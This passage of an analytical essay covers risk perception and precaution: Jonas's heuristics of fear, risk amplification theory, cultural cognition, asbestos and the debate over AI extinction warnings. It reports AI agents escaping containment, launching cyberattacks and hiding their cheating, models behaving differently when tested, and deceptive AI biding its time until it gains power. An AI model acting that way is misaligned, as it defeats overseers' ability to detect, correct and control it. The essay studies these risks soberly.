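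Jonas's defence of alarmists is fair, but it also protects people who were simply mistaken. Quiggin points out that officials knew in advance that they risked blame if they recommended waiting and a system failed, but could credit the repairs if they recommended full repairs and nothing happened. With Y2K, people could at least look at how unprepared countries and firms had fared. A danger to the whole world may allow no such comparison, so people would have to judge a warning by the evidence for it at the time. Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) argues that this evidence was poor for Y2K, because the warnings relied on anecdotes and consultants with a vested interest and had nothing like the scientific review behind climate warnings.

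### Which disasters should count?

An obvious objection to Jonas's rule is that any imagined disaster could justify a ban. If the mere possibility of extinction outweighs every benefit, someone could block a particle accelerator by imagining that it might destroy the Earth. Jonas can reply that imagining disasters and deciding what to do about them are separate stages. Dinneen quotes him as saying that knowledge of mere possibilities is enough for discovering moral principles, though not for predicting what will happen. People could then use frightening scenarios to find out what they want to protect, and demand evidence before they ban anything.

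That reply makes the rule more reasonable but weaker. Jonas gave priority to bad forecasts because people's knowledge of the future falls short of their power over it, so he can't demand strong evidence in every case. But without some minimum standard of evidence, whoever imagined the worst outcome would determine policy.

Inaction can also be dangerous. Without a way to deflect asteroids, humanity remains exposed to them, but a government that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to direct one towards it. Either choice could lead to extinction, so a rule against risking extinction cannot decide between them. Jonas held that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint. This argument is good when the existing situation is fairly safe and the new step is irreversible, but much weaker when people are already in danger. Even a mistaken precaution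 against a lesser threat takes money from other uses, as Quiggin's estimate for Y2K suggests.

Critics also worry about who would enforce the rule. Jonas wrote that a well-informed tyranny might handle an ecological crisis better than liberal democracy. He also considered whether rulers might need to deceive the public. Dinneen defends these passages as another use of the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten people into changing voluntarily before tyranny becomes the practical choice. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the memoirs Ferguson quotes, in which Jonas insisted that survival would require limits on freedom.

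### Fear and fatalism

Someone who accepts that a catastrophe is fated may conclude that nothing can stop it. Dupuy acknowledges this danger, saying that people who succeed too well in making the future seem fixed may lose sight of their purpose of preventing the catastrophe. Stolz thinks Anders's advice suits the present less well than it suited the 1950s, because the main problem is now "apocalypse fatigue" rather than blindness to the danger. He adds that predictions of climate doom provoke politicians into forced optimism about green growth, which provokes more predictions of doom.

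Jonas answers that fear is useful for drawing attention to a danger, but that people should then deliberate about it. Ferguson objects that Jonas gives them little guidance on how to do so without falling into despair or denial, and asks whether children should take part in the exercise at all. Philosophical argument cannot settle these worries, but experiments on fear messages can test some of them.

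Anders's parable offers a better answer than Jonas does, because it gives frightened people something to do. After Noah frightens the crowd, he goes back to his workshop, and that evening a carpenter and then a roofer arrive with skills the ark requires. People who fear a diffuse risk often have no such obvious task, which may be why the Americans whom Bostrom and colleagues surveyed felt less able to act on climate change than on the coronavirus.

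## How media, groups and institutions amplify or mute a risk

In Anders's parable, the crowd hears about the flood from Noah and cannot check whether he is right. Most people are in the same position with a diffuse risk. They don't measure the atmosphere or test AI models themselves, so their view of the danger depends on who tells them about it and how the message changed before it reached them.

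The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, that the typical hazards of industrial society, such as radiation and toxins in food, escape the human senses. People need theories, experiments and measuring instruments to detect them. Someone who eats fruit with pesticide on it can't tell from experience how much they have swallowed or whether it will harm them.

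After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, West Germany's federal radiation commission recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse set its limit at 20. Milk with 100 becquerels per litre was therefore acceptable under the federal limit but not under Hesse's, and consumers could not taste the difference. The sociologist Ulrich Beck concluded that deciding what counts as a hazard and who has to prove it confers a good deal of power.

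He exaggerated how new this was, since Victorians couldn't see the bacteria that gave them cholera either. His claim that modern hazards affect rich and poor alike also fits badly with the cases Nixon describes. But his main point applies strongly to AI, because the firms that create the hazard also own many of the instruments for measuring it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Plutonium behaves the same way whether or not a Geiger counter is measuring it, but the report adds that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

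### From signal to ripple

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, wanted to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern, while some serious ones cause hardly any. They borrowed an idea from communications theory, in which a transmitter doesn't simply relay a message. It strengthens some signals, weakens or drops others, and sends out a new message. *Risk amplification and attenuation* are the strengthening and weakening of a risk signal as media, groups and institutions pass it on. The process has five steps:

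1. An accident, a discovery or a published report produces signals about a risk.
2. "Amplification stations" pick up some of these signals, interpret them and pass them on. The stations include scientists, government agencies, news media, campaign groups and friends.
3. People attach values to what they have heard, check it against the views of those around them, and decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it.
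4. Their reactions have secondary effects, such as boycotts, new regulations or falling house prices.
5. Other people notice these effects and react in turn, so the consequences spread like ripples in a pond.

In an example from Kasperson and colleagues, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. Rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%.

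Reactions to a risk can also change the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

Institutions can filter information about a risk before the public hears anything. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount of the chemical into the air. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not about those from air.

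### What makes a signal louder

Kasperson and colleagues list four features of information that can amplify a risk: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. Heavy coverage can increase fear even when it is balanced, because reassurance may not cancel out an alarming claim. They quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. During the Three Mile Island accident, dramatic reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days were certain to frighten people more than a radiation reading would.

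Reassurance can backfire. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that when regulators say a contaminant in the water supply poses a very low risk compared with other risks, the public may conclude that the regulators don't care about the people who will be harmed. A scientific dispute over a study may similarly lead people to think that the experts don't understand the hazard, even though scientists argue about studies all the time.

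Ordinary conversation also amplifies risks. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a topic and had them pass it along a chain, each person writing a message for the next. The messages became more negative the further they travelled, especially on topics that people dread. Showing people the original information again partway along the chain did little to correct this.

Some effects of media coverage outlast the coverage itself. Clahsen and colleagues describe research in which the perceived risks of genetically modified food rose with media attention and seemed to fall as it declined. But people continued to see fewer benefits in the food for at least a year after the first reports.

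### How a risk goes quiet

Kasperson and colleagues give four examples of attenuated risks: indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (potent carcinogens found in peanut butter). Scientists had documented all four well, but the public showed relatively little interest. Kasperson and colleagues consider some attenuation indispensable, since nobody could cope with being fully alarmed by every hazard they meet in a day. Attenuation becomes dangerous when people underestimate a serious risk and put off protecting themselves.

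None of the four produces a single event that would send a strong signal. A smoker's death from lung cancer isn't news, and neither is a house with radon in its cellar. This points to a weakness in applying the model to diffuse risks, because it starts with a "risk event", which Kasperson and colleagues say is usually specific to a time and place. They also count reports and discoveries as events, such as a report that chlorofluorocarbons were depleting the ozone layer. The signal for a diffuse risk therefore often has to come from a publication.

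Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, measured how much media attention different risks get. Earlier researchers had usually counted articles about a single scare, such as swine flu, so they couldn't tell what other coverage it displaced. Bryce and colleagues instead searched for general risk vocabulary, such as "harm" and "uncertainty", and collected 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021. They sorted the articles into seven categories and looked for "signal events" that stood out from the usual coverage in each category.

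They found 14 signal events. The three in the environment category were Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima disaster and the 2017 hurricane season, all sudden and easy to film. Two decades of climate change produced signal events only through the weather. Environmental risk had some of the lowest coverage of any category, exceeding 1,000 articles in only one year, whereas domestic affairs fell below 3,000 only once. The comparison isn't quite fair, because domestic affairs covered 11 topics, from crime to education, while the environment had two main ones.

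Coverage of health risks grew by 2,368% during the COVID-19 outbreak, but the outbreak drew attention away from the opioid crisis and women's health. This fits the evidence that attention is limited better than the evidence that worry is limited, because an editor can drop a story about opioids without thinking that opioids have become safer.

### AI warnings and the trouble with "amplification"

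Scientists are among the most important amplification stations for AI risk. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told governments at the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to hide their cheating. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and in July he and the journalist Maria Ressa issued a message on the release of a UN scientific panel's report on AI. Kasperson and colleagues note that people tend to believe a factual statement more if they hear it several times, especially from different sources. A newspaper reader could easily mistake the speech and the two reports for independent sources. Bengio is connected to all three, although many other experts contributed to the reports.

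Who speaks can matter as much as what they say. A resignation "in conscience" is another of Kasperson and colleagues' strong signals, because people infer that managers are hiding something. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he added that Google had acted responsibly, but his departure was more memorable. Warnings from company leaders about their own products are more confusing, since many people distrust those leaders.

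It is much harder to say whether all this amplifies the risk of AI or merely reports it. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* notes that the model has faced doubts from the outset about what exactly is being amplified. The media coverage may be out of proportion to the risk, or the risk itself may have grown. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts. But the word "amplification" implies an original level, and their own examples take that level from technical assessments. This works tolerably well for radon because scientists broadly agree about the danger. Experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so one reader can see a front-page warning as hype and another as an understatement, and the model offers no way to determine which reader is right.

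Critics also say that nobody can test the model and that it only explains reactions after they have happened. Defenders reply that a framework can be useful without making predictions, for instance by organising data about public perceptions (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022, *The social amplification of risk framework*). This is a modest defence. Under the model, an outcry counts as amplification and the lack of one as attenuation, so no outcome counts against it. Researchers can test more specific claims within it. *Social amplification of risk*, an early analysis of 128 hazard events, found that social processes substantially shaped the economic and social effects, but that the amplification was systematically related to characteristics of the hazards and events, so the public's reactions were not arbitrary.

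### Cultural cognition

In the amplification model, people check a warning against the views of those around them, but the model does not predict which groups will accept it. *Cultural cognition* is the theory that people tend to form beliefs about risks that fit the values of their groups. It developed from *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that communities choose which dangers to fear partly to defend their way of life.

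Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, set this theory against the common view that people underestimate climate change because they don't understand the science. They surveyed 1,540 American adults, a nationally representative sample, and asked how much risk climate change posed to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 to 10. They also took three other measurements:

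- *Science literacy*, with true-or-false questions on basic physics and biology, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses.
- *Numeracy*, with 14 word problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.
- *Worldview*, with two scales. One ran from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian, which is roughly whether people should look after themselves or society should look after them.

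People with higher science literacy or numeracy were very slightly less worried about climate change (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09), the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were the problem. Worldview mattered far more. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average, and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. The theory's explanation is that hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, and accepting climate change would justify restricting them, whereas egalitarian communitarians already suspect industry of causing injustice.

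Concern rose slightly with science literacy and numeracy among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) but fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the people best equipped to understand the evidence. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about nuclear power.

Kahan and colleagues think it is rational for each person to believe what their group believes about a risk. Someone who works at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City and worries aloud about the climate may lose friends, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Neither person's beliefs can affect the climate, so both do best by agreeing with the people they depend on. People who are good with evidence are also good at finding reasons to agree. But the result is bad for everyone, because a society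 that forms its beliefs this way will be slow to recognise a common danger.

### How far the theory goes

The pattern is real, but the explanation is less secure. Kahan and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they couldn't observe anyone using their reasoning skills to protect an identity, and they say experiments should test the idea. The correlations are also tiny. Among hierarchical individualists, the correlation was −0.12, so science literacy and numeracy accounted for only about 1.4% of the differences in concern (−0.12 squared). The gap in concern between worldviews was much larger, and it existed at every level of knowledge.

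People might also polarise without wanting to fit in. Two people who trust different experts will interpret a new study differently, and the more each has read, the more background knowledge they will bring to that interpretation. This would produce the same pattern in a survey.

The questions about electrons and antibiotics measured general science knowledge, not knowledge of the climate. *Knowledge as a driver of public perceptions about climate change reassessed* (Shi, Visschers and colleagues, 2016) tested knowledge of climate change in six countries and found that people who knew more about its causes were more concerned. The United States may also be unusual. *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations* (Hornsey, Harris and Fielding, 2018) compared 25 countries and found that ideology predicted climate scepticism more strongly and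 consistently in the United States than in the other 24.

AI is an awkward test of cultural cognition. The theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will dismiss AI's dangers, because taking them seriously would justify restricting some of the world's largest companies. Earlier American surveys, however, found conservatives more worried about AI than liberals. Conservatism isn't identical to hierarchical individualism, and AI might threaten other things conservatives value. But a theory that can explain either result after the fact has the same weakness as the amplification model.

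Rafe, Baitullah and Das (*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, 2026) see more support for the cultural approach. They sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers about AI. The two largest were "concerned pragmatists" (42.8%) and people in "extreme alarm" (29.1%). Groups that worried more about AI also considered dangerous driving a more serious problem where they lived. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to underlying worldviews, but the same pattern would appear if some people were generally more anxious or tended to choose stronger answers in any survey.

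### Signals that institutions ignore

Public agencies and companies often miss warnings, even though their experts and instruments should make them less dependent than ordinary people on what others tell them. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents and found, in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), that disasters usually follow an *incubation period*. During this period, events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about danger accumulate without anyone noticing them or grasping what they mean. It ends when an accident makes the old beliefs impossible to hold.

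One of his cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal-mine waste slid down a hillside in October 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Heaps above the village had slid before, and in 1963 a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school below. But the Board thought of mining safety as an underground matter and had no proper policy for its waste heaps.

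Organisations can miss signals like these without anyone lying, and Turner identified several reasons why. Staff share assumptions about where danger lies, and they dismiss complaints from outsiders, who they assume don't understand the business. Information is spread across departments, so nobody has all of it. People may also deal with a visible "decoy" problem and believe they have dealt with the real one, much as competent handling of an early symptom can let a creeping crisis grow.

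Aberfan also complicates Beck's claim that people need experts to see a modern hazard. Villagers could see the heap, and some worried about it, but they lacked the standing to make an institution listen.

### Asbestos: a century of incubation

Turner's incubation period ends with an accident, but a diffuse harm may never cause one. Asbestos is the classic example. David Gee and Morris Greenberg told its history in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), a European Environment Agency collection of case studies. The table gives the main dates.

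| Year | What people found or did |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports that asbestos dust injures workers |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers |
| 1911 and 1917 | Britain's Factory Department finds too little evidence to justify further action |
| 1930 | A British government study finds asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of long-term workers at a factory in Rochdale |
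| 1931 | Britain regulates dust in asbestos manufacturing, but not where people use the products |
| 1955 | The epidemiologist Richard Doll reports that long-term Rochdale workers had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer |
| 1960 | Researchers in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in miners and in people who had merely lived near the mines |
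| 1969 | Britain tightens its rules, but still neglects users and the cancer risk |
| 1999 | The European Union agrees to ban the remaining uses of asbestos by 2005 |

Britain took 33 years to get from Deane's report to its first asbestos regulations, and Europe took another 68 to agree on a complete ban. Asbestos diseases appear decades after exposure, so healthy-looking workers made a factory seem safe, and those who fell ill had often left by then. Asbestos was also cheap, and its resistance to fire saved lives in ships and theatres. Industry could point to these benefits decades before the deaths occurred.

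The decisions of 1911 and 1917 are perhaps the most instructive, because officials treated a lack of evidence of harm as a reason not to act. They had little evidence partly because nobody had followed the workers' health systematically, and they could have started keeping records without banning anything. Doctors also had to prove harm almost from scratch for each disease. The 1931 rules dealt with asbestosis, and builders, plumbers and shipyard workers breathed the dust for another generation before doctors established the link with cancer.

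The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion in building and compensation costs. The estimate was made with hindsight, but most of the victims it counts were exposed after the first credible warning that asbestos could cause mesothelioma.

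### Risk registers

Governments now try to avoid such failures by keeping lists of dangers. One such list, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025*, mostly covers things that could happen on a particular day, such as a conventional attack on the British mainland. Officials imagine a reasonable worst case for each risk and place it on a grid according to its impact and its likelihood over the next few years.

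The grid works for a dam failure, which either happens in that period or doesn't, but it works badly for a process that has already begun, such as climate change. The probability of climate change is 100%, and its impact depends on whether one counts the next five years or the next hundred. Officials can add part of the process to the grid as an event, such as a severe heatwave, but then each heatwave looks like a separate piece of bad luck. A slow risk that never causes an emergency may not appear at all, in which case the civil servants who prepare for listed risks have no reason to think about it.

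In July 2025 the UK Government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate assessment of chronic risks, which it defines as longer-term challenges that erode the economy, communities, way of life or national security. It defines acute risks as events severe enough to need an emergency response. Officials say that assessing probability and impact is less effective for chronic risks because they are systemic and enduring. Instead, they reviewed the evidence on each risk, held workshops on how it might develop over the coming decades, and mapped how the risks affect one another.

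AI is one of the 26 chronic risks, under "technology and cyber security". The entry focuses on the most capable models and covers biased decisions, disinformation, job losses, crime and a possible arms race between countries. It also links AI to the acute risks of cyberattacks and of attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This resembles the accumulative route to catastrophe, in which AI weakens society and makes sudden shocks worse. The entry omits loss of human control over AI, which is one of the main dangers that Bengio and colleagues assess.

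Classifying AI as a chronic risk helps because someone now has to consider effects that build up over 20 years. But the 26 risks have no scores, so a minister can't use the list to decide whether AI deserves more money than plant pests, another risk on it. The chronic label may also suggest that there is plenty of time, but an abrupt AI failure would need the emergency planning that belongs to the other register. Politics can also affect what the government publishes about these risks. End-to-end encryption is one of the 26, but the government left out its assessment, explaining that the analysis was still under review.

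### The evidence dilemma

Even when a risk is on the right list, officials may be unsure when to act. Bengio and colleagues call this problem with AI an *evidence dilemma*. AI develops quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, also warns that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to use it.

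Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, but they have to rely on models, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future abilities. Even a careful review can go out of date quickly. Their report came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025. In it, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. By September, Bengio was describing escaped agents to the Security Council. This doesn't strictly contradict the report, which uses "loss of control" to mean that people have no clear way to regain it, but a government that had relied on the report might well have expected fewer such incidents that summer.

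Suppose a possible harm has a 10% chance of being real and would cost society 100 units. A precaution taken now would prevent all of it, but society would pay 5 units even if the harm turned out not to be real. Waiting for proof costs nothing if the harm isn't real, but if it is, society pays for the precaution and also suffers whatever damage it can no longer prevent.

- If the precaution can still prevent 90% of the harm once the proof arrives, waiting costs 1.5 on average (0.1 × (5 + 10)), so it is better to wait.
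- If it can prevent only 20% by then, waiting costs 8.5 (0.1 × (5 + 80)), so it is better to act now.
- If acting now would prevent only half the harm, because nobody yet understands the problem, it costs 10 on average (5 + 0.1 × 50), and waiting is slightly better again.

The case for acting before there is proof of harm depends on how much people could still do once they had proof, and on whether they already know what would help. With asbestos, nobody could remove fibres that a worker had inhaled 30 years earlier, but factories already knew how to control dust. A sudden AI takeover would leave little or no time to respond to proof. Gradual disempowerment would leave more time, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the means of reversing it as it proceeds. It is also less clear which early measures would work for AI than it was for asbestos. Governments can make it easier to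 decide whether to act early by gathering better evidence, for instance by requiring companies to report incidents, which is useful whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

### Warnings that came to nothing

The calculation also requires the probability that the warning is right, which can't be estimated from the asbestos case. Gee and Greenberg's chapter belongs to a book about warnings that proved correct, and Turner read inquiries into disasters that had happened, so both sources leave out the complaints and alarming studies that were not followed by harm.

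Someone who reads only disaster inquiries will learn that safety complaints matter, but will greatly overestimate how often ignored complaints are followed by a disaster. Suppose ten of 10,000 factories have a disaster within a decade, and investigators find that managers at nine of the ten had ignored safety complaints. If managers at 2,000 of the other factories had also ignored complaints, a factory with ignored complaints would be about 36 times as likely to have a disaster as one without, so the complaints were well worth investigating. But more than 99% of the factories with ignored complaints would have had no disaster.

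The European Environment Agency addressed this objection in a second volume in 2013. In the chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. One was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the whole population against an expected swine flu epidemic that never came.

Four out of 88 doesn't mean that 95% of warnings are right. Many of the 88 were cases that scientists hadn't yet settled, and Hansen and Tickner excluded alarms that had never led to regulation, as most false alarms probably never do. A fair test would list warnings before anyone knew the outcomes and follow every one. For a hazard like asbestos, that would have meant waiting about 60 years for the link with mesothelioma.

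## The case against extinction warnings about AI

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI that month, as they have at least once a year since 2023. Some critics consider such warnings a false alarm. Others think the warnings do more damage than an ordinary false alarm, because somebody profits from them or they hide real harms. The critics make four claims, and each needs different evidence.

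| Claim | What it concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI is speculative | Truth | Evidence that AI systems can escape control and do enormous damage |
| Companies warn of extinction to make their products look powerful and to steer regulation | Motive | Executives seeking rules that would cost them money, or similar warnings from people with nothing to sell |
| Films make the threat seem larger than it is and draw concern away from duller dangers | Effect | Signs that people worry about AI because of evidence, and worry no less about other things |
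| Warnings distract people from the harm AI does now | Effect | Concern and action on present harms holding steady as warnings spread |

Critics who establish one of these four claims still have to argue for the other three. For example, a company may profit from a warning that is true, and a person who gives a false warning may sincerely believe it.

### Is the danger too speculative?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many weak arguments. Many authors took AI's success at games and benchmarks as a sign of general ability. A good number made the danger depend on AI becoming conscious or sentient, with little evidence that it could. Estimates of probability were common, and Bareis and colleagues think they made guesses look like measurements. Almost nobody discussed the chips, electricity, investment and owners that an out-of-control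 AI would depend on.

Bad arguments for a danger don't show that the danger is small. The review by Bareis and colleagues also covered only papers in two academic databases up to September 2024, although much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and commentaries. They say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, yet conclude that policymakers need not give them priority. That conclusion depends on how likely those futures are, which a review of other people's reasoning can't establish.

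In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new AI method affects society only after companies have built products with it and organisations have changed how they work. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories.

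Narayanan and Kapoor think this delay gives people time to catch dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. Bostrom's paperclip-maker would therefore never get the power it needs. An AI system might behave well until it had that power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help people detect it. People can also audit systems, restrict what they can access, and install automatic cut-offs. Their analysis does not cover military AI.

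Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against the intentions of its developers or users, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that more research could help settle the question. A risk that is speculative in this sense can still deserve urgent attention. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They thought that chance was worth measuring further, and their measurements resolved the uncertainty. AI researchers have no measurement that would give them so clear an answer about misalignment.

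Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the erosion of trust. They compare these dangers to Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe, though they doubt that it would end in extinction. They are therefore sceptical mostly of a decisive takeover, and they take diffuse risks from AI very seriously.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe only what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities for worse ones. Someone could accept their account as the most likely future and still fear a 5% chance of disaster. Other critics dispute the account itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* questions whether caution slows companies down, and cites an untested update after which a popular website's built-in AI called itself "MechaHitler". Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed only that companies are careful with highly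 consequential tasks, and running a chatbot on a social network may not be one. But the episode shows that a firm can skip the tests their argument relies on.

They did make two predictions that people can check. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have already falsified such predictions or soon will. AI and humans are now very close at forecasting. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026. In a separate comparison that summer, the ten best bots tied with a team of ten professionals, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.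 Since a tie is not a meaningful lead, the forecasting prediction still narrowly holds for teams.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since refined their position. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework applies unless and until there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), written after the summer's incidents, took a position between those of AI safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

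By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They planned regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, though in the first test expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They still think slow-moving people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. Their optimism now depends less on limits to AI's abilities than on institutions that can cope with the disruption, so they want to strengthen those institutions. Asbestos is a reason to be cautious about relying on institutions, since the existing ones took decades to act on it.

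### Warnings as marketing

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the strongest version of the motive claim in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. In December 1953, American cigarette executives agreed to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new tactic. They advertise a future danger so that present harms seem minor and only their companies seem able to control the technology.

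His evidence is mainly a matter of timing:

- In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it.
- The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.
- That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction. Seconds later, she praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States.
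- A few months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

Other critics think companies gain from extinction warnings. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the extinction thesis an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power and says a speculative investment bubble has inflated the thesis.

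Kayser-Bril cites no document in which an executive describes such a plan, and he thinks executives more likely saw the story's power and used it than agreed on it in secret. The events also have other explanations. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so carrying on does not prove its leaders insincere, although Musk's decision to launch a new AI company that same year is harder to excuse. Von der Leyen may have wanted weaker rules to help European firms compete. Two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, organised the two open letters of 2023, not the companies, and leading scientists signed alongside the executives.

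Fear is also a risky way to sell a product. Kayser-Bril observes that the nuclear industry always minimised the danger of its reactors. It had good reason to, because public alarm after Three Mile Island brought stricter regulation and higher costs. If extinction warnings about AI were a scheme to avoid regulation, they had the opposite effect in California, where they led to a similar threat in 2024. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it. Narayanan and Kapoor, themselves critics of the bill, recall that some of its opponents were self-interested companies.

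Many people who give these warnings have no AI product to promote, though they may gain attention or research funding. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are professors, and Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon left jobs at AI companies. Some also ask for far more than the companies do. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement to slow down.

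Company leaders have also asked for binding rules. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, and that the companies asked the government to enforce a slowdown on everyone. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Amodei then proposed principles for legislation. As listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies with employee-level access, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

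Rules like these would cost Anthropic money and limit its freedom, which weakens the claim that companies want only voluntary rules. A sceptic can answer that a rich company can afford auditors more easily than a new rival can. Amodei also rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Rejecting a pause suits his company, but many people with no financial stake in it also reject one.

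Motives probably vary among executives, and one person may have several. Talk of "the industry" hides these differences. Bareis and colleagues, for example, credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring extinction risk into American policymaking, although he has publicly dismissed that risk. Proof that an executive was cynical would be a reason to ignore that executive's opinion and look for independent evidence, but it would not make AI any safer.

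### Skynet and the mole-rat

*On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) argues that threats differ in charisma, as species do. Conservationists know that people care more about Siberian tigers than about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. The idea of charisma comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to people whom others treat as having superhuman powers. Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, has plenty of charisma, while climate change has very little because rich people experience it mostly as bad weather.

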